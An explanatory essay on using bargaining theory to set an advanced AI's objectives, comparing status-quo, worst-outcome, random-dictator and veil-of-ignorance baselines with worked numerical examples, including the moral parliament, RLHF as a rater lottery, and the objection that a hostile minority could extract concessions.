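# Egalitarian and veil-of-ignorance baselines for bargaining over AI objectives

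## How the disagreement point shapes a bargain over an AI's objectives

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties with conflicting interests divide the gains from an agreement. Some writers on AI have suggested using it to set the objectives of an advanced system that acts for many people. The people, or their moral views, become parties to a real or imagined negotiation, and the AI pursues whatever they would agree on. The agreement depends heavily on what each party would get if the talks failed. If that fallback is the present distribution of wealth and power, the bargain tends to favour those who already have both. The alternatives give people more equal starting positions.

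A system whose actions affect millions of people has to act on some ranking of outcomes, and those people rank outcomes differently. Better information would remove some of the conflict, but probably not all of it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disagreements among reasonable people that no appeal to facts can settle, because the people disagree partly about which facts matter. OpenAI similarly holds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that greater intelligence does not determine how a model should trade one value against another. Somebody therefore has to supply a rule for combining values, even if only by default.

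In 2026, AI developers set their models' objectives. OpenAI's staff draft and approve the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. At Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution* the values the company wants its Claude models to hold. OpenAI takes public feedback and Anthropic consulted outside experts, but neither document results from a bargain among the people it affects.

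### The bargaining model

A *party* to the bargain can be a person, a group or a *value system*, meaning a set of goals or moral views that ranks possible futures. A party's *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is by that party's standards, and it comes from how the party ranks gambles. For example, if a party is indifferent between getting B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between the utilities of A and C.

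The *feasible outcomes* are everything the parties could jointly bring about, including lotteries over other outcomes. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. It usually contains many outcomes, so the parties can still disagree about which one to choose. The *disagreement point* is the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement, and a *baseline* is the rule that fixes this point or takes its place.

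Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, work out a version of this model in which the parties are moral theories. They have in mind one person who is unsure which theory is right, and they give each theory a weight equal to that person's credence in it. For an AI that serves a population, the natural weight is the share of people who hold a view. The formula is the same in both settings. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises

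(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × …

with one factor for each party. Here u₁ is the first party's utility from the outcome, d₁ is its utility at the disagreement point, and w₁ is its *bargaining weight*. Only outcomes that leave every party at or above its disagreement utility are in the running. This is the weighted *Nash bargaining solution*, after the mathematician John Nash.

With equal weights, the Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Garrido-Merchán lists in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). The rule must choose a point on the Pareto frontier. It must treat parties alike when their positions are alike. Removing outcomes it did not choose must not change its choice, provided the disagreement point stays the same. And its choice must not depend on the scale used to measure anyone's utility. The weighted version relaxes the equal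 treatment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that, because the weights are exponents and exponents add, splitting one party into two identical parties that share its weight changes nothing, so a movement with 30% of the population gains nothing by registering as two movements of 15%.

The condition about scale matters most for value systems, because there is no obvious common unit for the goals of, for example, a religious traditionalist and an animal-rights utilitarian. Suppose one party multiplies all its utilities by 1,000, including its disagreement utility. Its gain from every outcome is then 1,000 times larger. This multiplies the product for every outcome by the same constant, 1,000 raised to that party's weight, so the outcome with the largest product stays the same. Adding a constant to a party's utilities also makes no difference, because subtracting d from u cancels the constant.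 If the rule added up utilities instead, the party that multiplied its numbers by 1,000 would get nearly everything it wanted.

A drawback of this immunity is that the formula cannot account for one party caring more than another in any absolute sense. The formula is also sensitive to attitudes to risk, since those determine the shape of each party's utility. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a pie divided between one party whose utility equals its share and a more cautious party whose utility is the square root of its share. If both get nothing when they disagree, the formula gives the cautious party one third of the pie.

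The model also assumes that each party can measure its own values on a single scale, although it needs no common scale between parties. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes up the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no single utility function completely captures even one person's values. Relatedly, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that some moral theories do not rank gambles in the way the model requires, and that they do not know how to adapt the model to include those theories.

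### Dividing 100 units

A small example shows how much the disagreement point can affect the division. Two parties have 100 units of a resource to divide, each party's utility equals the number of units it gets, and their weights are equal. Without a deal, the first party would have 70 units, the second would have 10, and the remaining 20 would be wasted, so an agreement adds 20 units. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, is (80, 20), where each party gains 10 and the product is 100. At (75, 25), the gains are 5 and 15, and the product is only 75. If the disagreement point is instead (40, 40), an agreement still adds 20 units and each party still gains 10, but the solution is (50, 50).

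The second party gets 20 units in one case and 50 in the other only because the fallback differs. The total, the parties' tastes and the value of cooperating are the same in both cases.

| Disagreement point | Weights | Range of possible shares for the first party | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 10) | equal | 70 to 90 | (80, 20) |
| (40, 40) | equal | 40 to 60 | (50, 50) |
| (45, 40) | equal | 45 to 60 | (52.5, 47.5) |
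| (70, 10) | 0.1 and 0.9 | 70 to 90 | (72, 28) |
| (40, 40) | 0.1 and 0.9 | 40 to 60 | (42, 58) |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the disagreement point influences a bargain in two ways. One is that it excludes any outcome that would leave a party worse off than disagreement would. For example, a fallback of (70, 10) rules out an even split of (50, 50) before any weighing starts, because the first party would lose 20 units.

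The fallback also affects the choice among the outcomes it does not exclude. A party that stands to gain little from a deal is in a stronger position, since it would lose little if bargaining failed. The formula reproduces this because it responds to proportional changes in each party's gain. With equal weights and a fallback of (70, 10), the split (72, 28) gives the first party a gain of 2 and the second a gain of 18. Moving one unit to the first party raises its gain by half and cuts the other's by only an eighteenth, so the product of the gains rises from 36 to 51. Further transfers raise the product until the gains are equal. The third row of the table isolates this effect, since a fallback of (45, 40) does not exclude the even split, but the first party still gets more than half.

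In this example, a party gains half a unit in the final deal for each unit added to its own fallback or taken away from the other party's.

Giving a party more weight may do little to offset a poor disagreement point. In the fourth row, the second party has nine tenths of the weight, as it might if it represented 90% of the population, but it receives only 28 units. This is because the weights divide only the 20 units that agreement adds, while the disagreement point has already allotted the other 80. Anyone who wants to make a bargain democratic by weighting parties by population should therefore examine the disagreement point first.

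How far this carries over to an AI's objectives depends on how directly the parties' aims compete. Dividing a fixed stock is the worst case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider three options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two parties, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The middle option is the solution whenever each party's bargaining weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. It is also fairly robust to changes in the disagreement point. With equal weights, it remains the solution as the first party's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 0.4. At 0.5, the solution is a lottery between the first and middle options, worth about (0.75, 0.58).

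*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes two agents who have been splitting something equally and find, on closer inspection, that they care about entirely different aspects of it. Each can then have everything it wants, and the Nash solution moves from (½, ½) to (1, 1). When one outcome is best for everybody, the disagreement point is irrelevant. Some value systems may be compatible in this way. But when their holders want the same resources for incompatible purposes, or object to what others would do with their share, the choice of baseline has large consequences.

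### Power bias and arbitrariness

The worry that bargaining rewards the strong came up early in discussions of what an AI should pursue. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they were better informed. In *CEV-inspired models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong from January 2012 or earlier, participants tried to turn the idea into something one could calculate. One of them raised the option of simulated bargaining, in which the AI works out what deal people would strike, but objected that it is "biased in favor of rich and powerful people". The table shows why. A faithful simulation of a billionaire and a subsistence farmer copies their holdings along with their values, so the simulated billionaire would lose little by refusing a deal. Another participant asked whether wealth that someone had saved should count for nothing,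 and someone replied that wealth from inheritance, lottery wins or robbery confers the same bargaining power.

A bargain has *power bias* if its outcome depends on who currently holds power or wealth, with everyone's values held fixed. One can test for it by swapping two parties' holdings while keeping their values the same. If the disagreement payoffs of 70 and 10 came from present holdings, the swap changes the result from (80, 20) to (20, 80). An uneven disagreement point does not by itself prove power bias. A party might have a high fallback because its values are easy to satisfy, in which case swapping holdings would not change the outcome.

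Arbitrariness is a separate defect. A baseline is arbitrary to the extent that the outcome depends on a feature of the set-up that nobody has a good reason to treat as decisive.

The opening post of the CEV discussion proposed rescaling each person's utility so that the worst the AI could do to them counts as 0 and the best as 1, then adding up the results. This rule avoids one problem, because it ignores wealth, but runs into the other. Suppose Alice and Bob both like cookies, and Bob also hates whippings. The possibility of a whipping widens the range of Bob's utilities, so each cookie counts for less after rescaling, and the rule gives Alice more cookies than Bob. One participant complained that the size of Alice's bonus depends on the properties of whips that nobody ever uses.

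The Nash solution has the same problem under the *worst-outcome baseline*, which gives each party its lowest utility among the available outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Three proposals are worth (10, 10), (20, 0) and (15, 9) to the two views. With equal weights, the disagreement point is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is the third proposal, (15, 9). Abdullah then receives a fourth proposal, for migraine research that involves injecting enormous numbers of chemicals into rats. It is worth (−50, 0), and neither view would choose it. Adding it lowers the animal-inclusive view's fallback to −50 and shifts the solution to (10, 10), at that view's expense, even though nobody's power has changed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking each party's worst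 outcome only from the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat experiments.

The *status quo baseline* gives each party what its present power and holdings would secure. When governments bargain over a joint project, there is a fact, however hard to estimate, about what each would get on its own, so the negotiators don't get to choose the disagreement point. The baseline also favors the powerful about as much as any baseline can, though some people defend it by arguing that the powerful would accept nothing less.

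### When nobody is really bargaining

A hypothetical bargain does not come with a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, and that no empirical fact obviously determines what would happen if they failed to agree. The same is true when an AI simulates a negotiation among billions of people or among value systems. The simulation needs a disagreement point, and its designer has to choose one. Garrido-Merchán, writing about training several AI agents together, calls the disagreement point something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit".

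Leaving the disagreement point implicit does not make it neutral. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as one possible disagreement point. For an AI's objectives, this would presumably mean that the system stays switched off until the parties agree. Each party would meanwhile keep what it has now, so this is the same as the status quo baseline.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt advise choosing whichever disagreement point makes the theory's verdicts satisfactory. That seems reasonable for a philosopher testing a theory against considered judgements, but the advice is harder to follow when bargaining over an AI's objectives, because the parties disagree about which verdicts are satisfactory. A designer who adjusts the baseline until the results look right has in effect decided the dispute. The baseline therefore needs some justification that people can assess before they know whom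 it favours.

Three alternatives to the status quo could be justified in that way. The *random-dictator point* gives each party its expected utility from a lottery that picks one party to decide everything. An *equal endowment* gives each person the same share of resources before any trade, and the parties bargain from what they could secure with those shares. The *original position* has no disagreement point and selects the objectives people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will turn out to be.

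## Random dictatorship: giving each value system a chance to decide alone

The random-dictator point is the expected utility each party would get from a lottery that picks one party to decide everything. Each party's chance of being picked equals its bargaining weight, so if the weights match population shares, a value system held by 30% of the population has a 30% chance. The parties bargain from these expected utilities, and the lottery is held only if they fail to reach a deal.

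Present wealth does not affect this baseline. If a billionaire and a subsistence farmer swapped holdings and kept their values, neither their chances of being chosen to decide nor their favourite outcomes would change, so the baseline passes the test for power bias. Wealth could still matter indirectly, for example by paying for advertising that wins a value system more adherents.

Each party also has a guaranteed minimum. If utility runs from 0 for a party's worst available outcome to 1 for its best, a party with a weight of 0.3 gets 1 if it wins the draw and at least 0 if it loses. Its fallback is therefore worth at least 0.3, and no bargain can leave it with less. How far the fallback exceeds 0.3 depends on what the other parties would do with total control. A party that wants to harm others lowers their fallbacks towards the minimum.

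In the example of dividing 100 units, equal weights give each party an even chance of taking everything, which is worth 50 units to it. No division is better for both parties than (50, 50), so they split the units evenly, whatever they owned before. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the result is (10, 90). The same weights gave the second party only 28 units when the disagreement point was (70, 10).

### The moral parliament

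In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a related procedure for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and he developed it with Toby Ord. Such a person imagines a *moral parliament* in which every theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the parliament a rule called *proportional chances voting*. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

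Newberry and Ord distinguish this from random dictatorship, because the winning ballot may name a compromise that was nobody's first choice. If the negotiations fail, however, the delegates will presumably vote for their own favourites, and the vote becomes a random-dictator lottery. Proportional chances voting therefore amounts to bargaining from the random-dictator point, at least if the alternatives are a deal among everybody and no deal at all. (Some delegates could also strike a deal among themselves, which the Nash formula ignores.)

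In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% to a ban on eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If the delegates voted for their favourites, pork pie would have a 40% chance of winning. But three of the four groups strongly oppose it, one strongly opposes the clams, and none strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on curry. It is hard to see what the human-welfare delegates gain from this deal if dinner is the only decision. The deal makes more sense if the other delegates support them in return on motions that matter more to them.

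If the lottery were actually held, it could select an option that almost nobody supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide while they negotiate and vote, and then choosing the option with the most votes. They concede that real politicians would notice the deception, but a person can stipulate what imaginary delegates believe. An AI could presumably do the same with simulated parties.

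They think this version still protects minorities, but that seems right only when there is a compromise the majority could vote for. If 51% of delegates want one thing, 49% want another and there is nothing in between, the smaller group has a 49% chance under a lottery but loses that guaranteed minimum when votes are counted, because the majority always wins.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list the random-dictator lottery as one of several candidate disagreement points in the Nash framework, but they do not settle on any of them.

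### How the lottery protects a majority

The random-dictator point and the worst-outcome baseline often lead to the same result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two parties face only two options, and lotteries between them, a bargain that starts from the worst outcomes ends at the random-dictator point. A bargain that starts from the random-dictator point stays there, since no deal improves on it for both parties. The two baselines lead to different results when a third option offers a good compromise.

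Take the three options from earlier, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), but now give the first party a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 0.2. The lottery leads to the first option with probability 0.8 and to the last with probability 0.2, so the random-dictator point is (0.8, 0.2). The deals worth considering mix the first option with the compromise. If the compromise has probability t, the parties get 1 − 0.3t and 0.7t, and the Nash solution maximises

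(0.2 − 0.3t)^0.8 × (0.7t − 0.2)^0.2

The best t is about 0.36. From the worst-outcome baseline, where the disagreement point is (0, 0), it is two thirds.

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Probability of the compromise | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-dictator point | (0.8, 0.2) | 36% | (0.89, 0.25) |
| Worst-outcome baseline | (0, 0) | 67% | (0.80, 0.47) |

The lottery protects the majority, which already expects 0.8 without a deal and so would refuse the pure compromise, which gives it only 0.7. The worst-outcome baseline gives the majority nothing if there is no deal, which makes its bargaining position much weaker. The majority then ends with 0.8, the same as it would expect from the lottery, and the minority gets the entire benefit of cooperating. When bargaining starts from the random-dictator point, the parties share that benefit, with the majority getting 80% of the largest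 gain it could have had and the minority getting 20% of its own largest gain.

The minority might object that its small weight counts against it in both the fallback and the division of the gains. Dividing the gains with equal exponents would give about (0.86, 0.33), but a party could then do better by registering as two, which the weighted formula prevents. The lottery also makes an outright compromise rarer, because the middle option is now the solution only when each party's weight is between roughly 0.44 and 0.56, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 under the worst-outcome baseline.

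The gains from a deal also depend on how many decisions the parties negotiate over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a budget on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. The budget matters more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters more under common-sense morality. If the two theories bargain over each decision separately, they have only two options each time and end up tossing a coin, which has an expected value of 0 for each theory on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both decisions together, they can agree to fund work on extinction risk and not to kill, which is worth 9 to each.

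### Whether honesty pays

If the parties actually hold the lottery, none of them gains by misreporting its values, because a party's report matters only when that party wins the draw, and then its best report is its true favourite. A commenter in *CEV-inspired models* recommended a 50–50 draw between two people's favourite outcomes for this reason. Under the thread's main proposal, which adds up rescaled utilities, people can gain by exaggerating the differences they can realistically hope to influence.

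The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, under certain conditions, random dictatorships are the only voting rules under which no voter can ever raise its expected utility by submitting a false ranking. A random dictatorship gives each voter a fixed probability of being the one whose favourite wins. The theorem covers rules that may use chance. It assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes, that each voter can submit any ranking without ties, and that the rule must choose an outcome if every voter ranks it first.

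The theorem does not apply when these conditions fail. With only two outcomes, for example, a majority vote also gives nobody a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem assumes people could have any possible preferences. In the paper's setting, preferences have a simpler structure, and a separate majority vote on each question also gives nobody a reason to lie.

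A bigger limitation is that this advantage belongs to the lottery, which is used only if bargaining fails. A bargain that starts from the random-dictator point uses each party's full utilities, so a party can gain by misreporting them. In the three-option example, suppose the second party claims that the compromise is worth only 0.5 to it instead of 0.7. Its favourite has not changed, so the fallback remains (0.8, 0.2). But the party now appears to need a higher chance of the compromise to gain from the bargain, so the formula raises the probability from 36% to 45%. The second party's true utility rises from 0.25 to 0.32, at the majority's expense.

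A commenter in *CEV-inspired models* argued that, in general, a rule cannot both reach the Pareto frontier and leave nobody with a reason to lie. A permanent dictatorship is an exception, but not a helpful one. Another commenter suggested working out what people would have done if they had expected a lottery, and then applying a rule that reaches the frontier. Like the misinformed delegates in the moral parliament, this works only if somebody can control or reconstruct what the parties believe. False reports would be less of a problem for an AI that could accurately infer people's values from other evidence.

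The incentive to vote honestly can also undermine compromise. A delegate's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the delegate would rather it named their favourite option. A delegate who has promised to vote for a compromise therefore does better by breaking the promise, so compromise under proportional chances voting needs promises that delegates can enforce. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends a similar scheme called lottery voting, in which one randomly selected vote decides, and suggests public ballots to help groups trust each other's promises.

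Saunders also reports an objection that conflicts with the hopes for the moral parliament, which is that nobody has a reason to accept half a cake when they have a chance of the whole cake. Whether this is true depends on the compromise. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, a party with an even chance of winning has no reason to prefer a certain outcome worth 0.5, but it does have reason to prefer one worth 0.7. So a lottery encourages agreement when both parties consider the compromise good and promises are binding. Otherwise, it may encourage them to hold out.

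### One model that reproduces the lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for an AI that makes many small decisions, one model can have the same expected effects as a lottery over who controls the AI, so control need not go to a single winner.

They study a model that answers questions by choosing between two options, with some randomness. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the options, with different weights for different people. They summarise the model's behaviour in a list of numbers, one for each feature, called its *impact*. To calculate it, they take the difference in features between the two options for each question, multiply it by the model's probability of choosing the first option minus one half, and average the results over all questions. A person's welfare is the sum of the numbers in this list, each multiplied by the weight that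 person gives to the feature. A welfare of zero means that the model serves the person no better than random answers would.

Each person has an ideal impact, which is the impact of a model that always chooses as that person would. The expected impact of a random dictatorship is the average of these ideals, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, so this average is also in the set. A single fixed model can produce the average exactly if the average is in the set's interior, and can come arbitrarily close if it is on the boundary. Each person then gets the same expected welfare from the model as from the random dictatorship.

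The single model does this by varying its answers, which has the same expected effect as drawing a new person for every question. With enough questions, nobody has to lose everything. The same is not true of a one-off, irreversible choice of what a powerful AI should pursue.

Developers may already be running something close to this lottery. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, usually ignoring who made which comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that the trained model has the same expected effect as picking a rater at random for each question and copying that rater's choice, provided the mix of questions in training matches the mix in use. RLHF approaches a true random dictatorship if raters also always choose the response they prefer and each rater's share of the ratings, which sets their chance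 of being picked, stays the same from question to question.

Real raters are less consistent, which can reward dishonesty. If a rater's probability of choosing a response depends on how strongly they prefer it, a rater who answers as if they cared twice as much gains influence over the model. There is no optimal amount of exaggeration, because exaggerating more always helps the rater more.

#### What the lottery costs

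Random dictatorship pays no attention to how much people care. Suppose that 99 people each slightly prefer A, by 1 unit, and one person prefers B by 1,000 units. Choosing B instead of A would raise total welfare by 901 units, but the lottery picks B only one time in 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the problem has no limit. Whatever chances the designer assigns, there are preferences for which the lottery achieves less than any given fraction, however small, of the best total. (The proof assumes that the total does not count only one person's welfare and that the model's behaviour can vary in at least two independent ways.)

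This result assumes that different people's welfare can be measured in a common unit, which the Nash solution does not require. Someone who thinks no such unit exists for value systems can reject the claim that the lottery wastes welfare. But the example is still uncomfortable, because the one person may be right that far more is at stake for them.

The largest test on real data used 2,387 people who had each given at least 20 ratings in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over AI responses collected in five countries. An equal-chance lottery gave 26.0% less total welfare than the best achievable model. Some people did worse than they would have with random answers, though this also happened under RLHF and under the model that maximised total welfare. When the researchers treated people's choices as nearly free of error, welfare varied less between people under the lottery than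 under either alternative.

In three other datasets, the loss was 15.7% for choices about who should receive a kidney, 31.0% for choices about where to send donated food, and 41.8% for trolley problems, in which an accident will kill one group or another. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. On average, the majority led by 66 percentage points on the kidney questions and by 41 on the trolley problems.

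These figures depend on how well the model captures people's preferences. On comparisons it had not seen, it predicted 74.5% of choices about AI responses but only 60.1% of choices in trolley problems. The method also assumes that people who choose more consistently care more about the outcome, which is a debatable way to compare strength of feeling.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose several ways to limit harm by setting a minimum welfare for each person. One is to maximise total welfare while ensuring that nobody does worse than under the lottery. This uses the random-dictator point as a disagreement point but replaces the Nash product with a sum. Some model can always satisfy the condition, or come arbitrarily close, because the lottery itself does. The solution gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Unlike the Nash product, the sum may leave some people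 with exactly their lottery welfare while all the gains go to others.

They report no experiment with this minimum. When they set other minimums for the Community Alignment raters, average welfare fell as the minimums rose, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

### What a chance is worth to the loser

If the parties fail to agree and have to draw a name, one party gets everything it wants and the others may get nothing. The losers can reasonably question whether having a fair chance beforehand did them any good.

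Saunders makes the best case for a lottery, which concerns a minority that would lose every majority vote. Suppose three quarters of a society care only about cost, one quarter care about beauty, and they face four decisions about pollution and city planning. Majority rule gives all four to the larger group. Tossing a coin each time would give the smaller group two on average, which seems too many. Lottery voting gives it one on average, in proportion to its size. Saunders draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims. Where people cannot share a good, proportional chances may be the closest substitute. A lottery also keeps the organiser's biases out of the result.

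The substitute can turn out to be worth nothing, since the smaller group in this example has a 32% chance of losing all four votes. Saunders replies that the fairness lies in the procedure, and that even an unlucky minority enters the next vote with a real chance of winning. That is a good reply when there is a next vote, but if one draw settled what an extremely powerful AI would do from then on, a value system held by a quarter of the population would have a 75% chance of losing and no second attempt. Saunders thinks lotteries are easier to justify when the stakes are relatively small, the participants trust each other and none of the options is terrible. A contest for control of such an AI would probably meet none of these conditions.

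Saunders would also let courts strike down results that violate rights, and might exclude options with less than, say, 10% of the vote. The threshold would keep out fringe extremists, but it would also take away the guaranteed minimum from all small value systems, including harmless ones.

Another problem with holding the draw is that lotteries are most appropriate for goods that people cannot divide, such as a single kidney. Value systems could share much of what they might want from an AI, including land, energy and computing time, so drawing lots for all of it would be strange.

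These objections are much weaker when the lottery is a fallback. A party with a 25% chance of total control can trade that chance for an agreement it values at least as much, so the parties can avoid leaving the future to a draw. But the agreement may itself involve chance. In the three-option example, the Nash solution of (0.89, 0.25) consists of a 36% chance of the compromise and a 64% chance of the first party's favourite, which is worth nothing to the second party.

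Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this indifference to ex post risk a drawback of the Nash approach in general. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to give his charity budget to poverty relief or to animal welfare. If each of his moral theories values every extra pound equally, the formula rates splitting the budget no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. A designer could require the AI to share resources instead of drawing lots whenever every party values the two equally in expectation. No party would expect to lose anything by its own measure, but the rule helps only where such a division exists.

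### Parties with several favourites

The random-dictator point is also not always well defined. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the definition fails when one party is indifferent between two or more top options and some other party is not. If the indifferent party is chosen to decide, what the others can expect depends on how it breaks the tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open how to repair the definition.

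Kira's dinner has this problem. The ban on pork permits both the linguine and the curry. Suppose the view that counts all animals assigns 1 to the curry and 0 to the other two dishes. Its own 10% chance of winning gives it a fallback of 0.1. That rises to 0.3 if the pork ban would choose the curry when drawn, but stays at 0.1 if it would choose the linguine. Even if the definition excluded exact ties, the pork ban's trivial preference for one dish over the other would determine whether the animal view's fallback is 0.1 or 0.3.

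A standard fix is to draw a second party to choose among the winner's favourites, then a third if a tie remains. In Kira's case, the pork ban wins the first draw 20% of the time. One of the other three views then chooses between linguine and curry, and only the view that counts all animals prefers curry. That view has a one in eight chance of winning the second draw, so its fallback becomes 0.125. The incentive to be honest remains, but a trivial preference can still have a large effect.

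Ties could be common, because many real value systems concern only part of what an AI might do. People who want only for their religious community to survive undisturbed would be equally satisfied by a vast number of futures, including ones that differ enormously for everybody else. If such a party won the lottery, the tie-breaking rule would determine much of what the other parties could expect.

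## When a value system wants to harm others

A lottery over who decides gives some power to everyone in it, including people who would use total control to make others suffer. Even a small chance of that outcome may frighten the others into large concessions. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), which criticizes a version of coherent extrapolated volition that uses the moral parliament. In that version, each living person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what kind of successor the AI should build, believing that a lottery will settle the vote.

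Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem does not come from misunderstanding what people want. A small group of fanatics regards everyone else as heretics and wants the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment might bring it about, and if they fear it enough, they agree to vote for the lesser one.

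The lesser punishment can still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and then torments those minds. The argument requires only that a clever enough AI could think of something far worse.

The original moral parliament rarely faces this problem, because the moral theories that one person finds plausible seldom imply that each other's followers should suffer. Among billions of people, some will want those with other values to suffer. If delegates no longer believed that a lottery would decide the vote, the fanatics would lose their leverage but, as Cederborg points out, any narrow majority could impose its will on everyone else.

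Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, accepted the objection in a 2023 note added to the Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. According to the note, that 1% can "steal the entire future" if bargaining starts from the random-dictator point, which is reason enough to choose a different baseline.

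According to an older passage of the Arbital article, one advantage of the parliament is that a minority can concentrate its influence on what matters most to it. People who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could prevent it, for example, because few others would gain much from it. But the same feature means that potential victims have to give up other things to avoid hell, because they care more than anyone about avoiding it.

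### How much the harmful party gets

Suppose that there are 100 people. One of them, the harmful party, values hell for the rest at 1, having all the resources for harmless purposes at 0.5, and heaven for the rest at 0. The other 99 agree with each other. They value heaven at 1, having no resources at 0 and hell at −100. The harmful party would choose hell if drawn, and anyone else would choose heaven, so the random-dictator point is

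harmful party: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

everyone else: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Having nothing is worth 0, so the 99 would rather surrender everything than face the lottery. The lottery's guaranteed minimum doesn't help them. If their utilities are rescaled to run from 0 for hell to 1 for heaven, the lottery is worth the promised 0.99, but surrendering everything is worth about 0.9901.

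However, the Nash solution does not select every deal that the parties would accept. The harmful party is in a weak position too, because without a deal it has only a 1% chance of getting hell. Harmless use of 2% of the resources would be worth just as much to it. If s is its share of the resources, the Nash solution with population weights maximises

(0.5s − 0.01)^0.01 × (1 − s + 0.01)^0.99

The first gain is 0.5 × (s − 0.02), and the factor of 0.5 does not affect which s is best. The remaining terms, s − 0.02 and 1.01 − s, sum to 0.99. Their product is largest when each term's share of that sum is proportional to its exponent, so s − 0.02 = 0.01 × 0.99 and s = 0.0299. The harmful party gets about 3% of the resources, and nobody goes to hell.

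This is three times its share of the population, but far less than the entire future. Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow if the harmful party could make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. The moral parliament has a voting rule but no formula for the negotiations before the vote, so it does not rule out such a demand.

The result is also sensitive to the weights. If the lottery still draws individuals but the harmful party and the rest bargain as two blocs with equal weight, then s − 0.02 is half of 0.99, so the harmful party gets 51.5% of the resources. If the two blocs also had equal chances in the lottery, the disagreement point would be (0.5, −49.5), and the Nash solution would include a 25% chance of hell. Treating value systems as equals regardless of their size would therefore be very dangerous.

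The harmful party's share also rises with the badness of hell. If the others value hell at −H, their gain from a deal is 0.01 + 0.01H − s, and the two terms add up to 0.01 × (H − 1). With population weights, this gives

s = 0.02 + 0.0001 × (H − 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two equal-weight blocs, 0.005 replaces 0.0001.

| Value of hell to the others | Their fallback | Harmful party's share, population weights | Harmful party's share, equal-weight blocs |
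|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 3.0% | 51.5% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 12.0% | 100% |
| −9,801 | −97.02 | 100% | 100% |

With population weights, the harmful party gets everything once hell is about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good. At that ratio, the others would give up everything to avoid a gamble with about a 1 in 9,800 chance of hell and heaven otherwise. They would accept total surrender at a much lower ratio, 99. The gap is wider for smaller harmful groups. If one person in 1,000 were harmful, the others would accept surrender at a ratio of about 1,000, but the formula would select it only at about a million.

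The worst-outcome baseline does worse than the lottery in this example. Under it, the others' fallback is −100 and the harmful party's is 0, so the Nash solution gives the harmful party all the resources even when hell is worth only −100 to the others. Taking each party's worst outcome from the Pareto frontier, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggested, makes no difference, because hell is the harmful party's favourite outcome and is therefore on the frontier.

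The bargain rewards a party for having hostile values. This is not power bias, since swapping people's wealth would not change any of the numbers. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes a man who wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra resources, and who gets more of them the more hateful he is.

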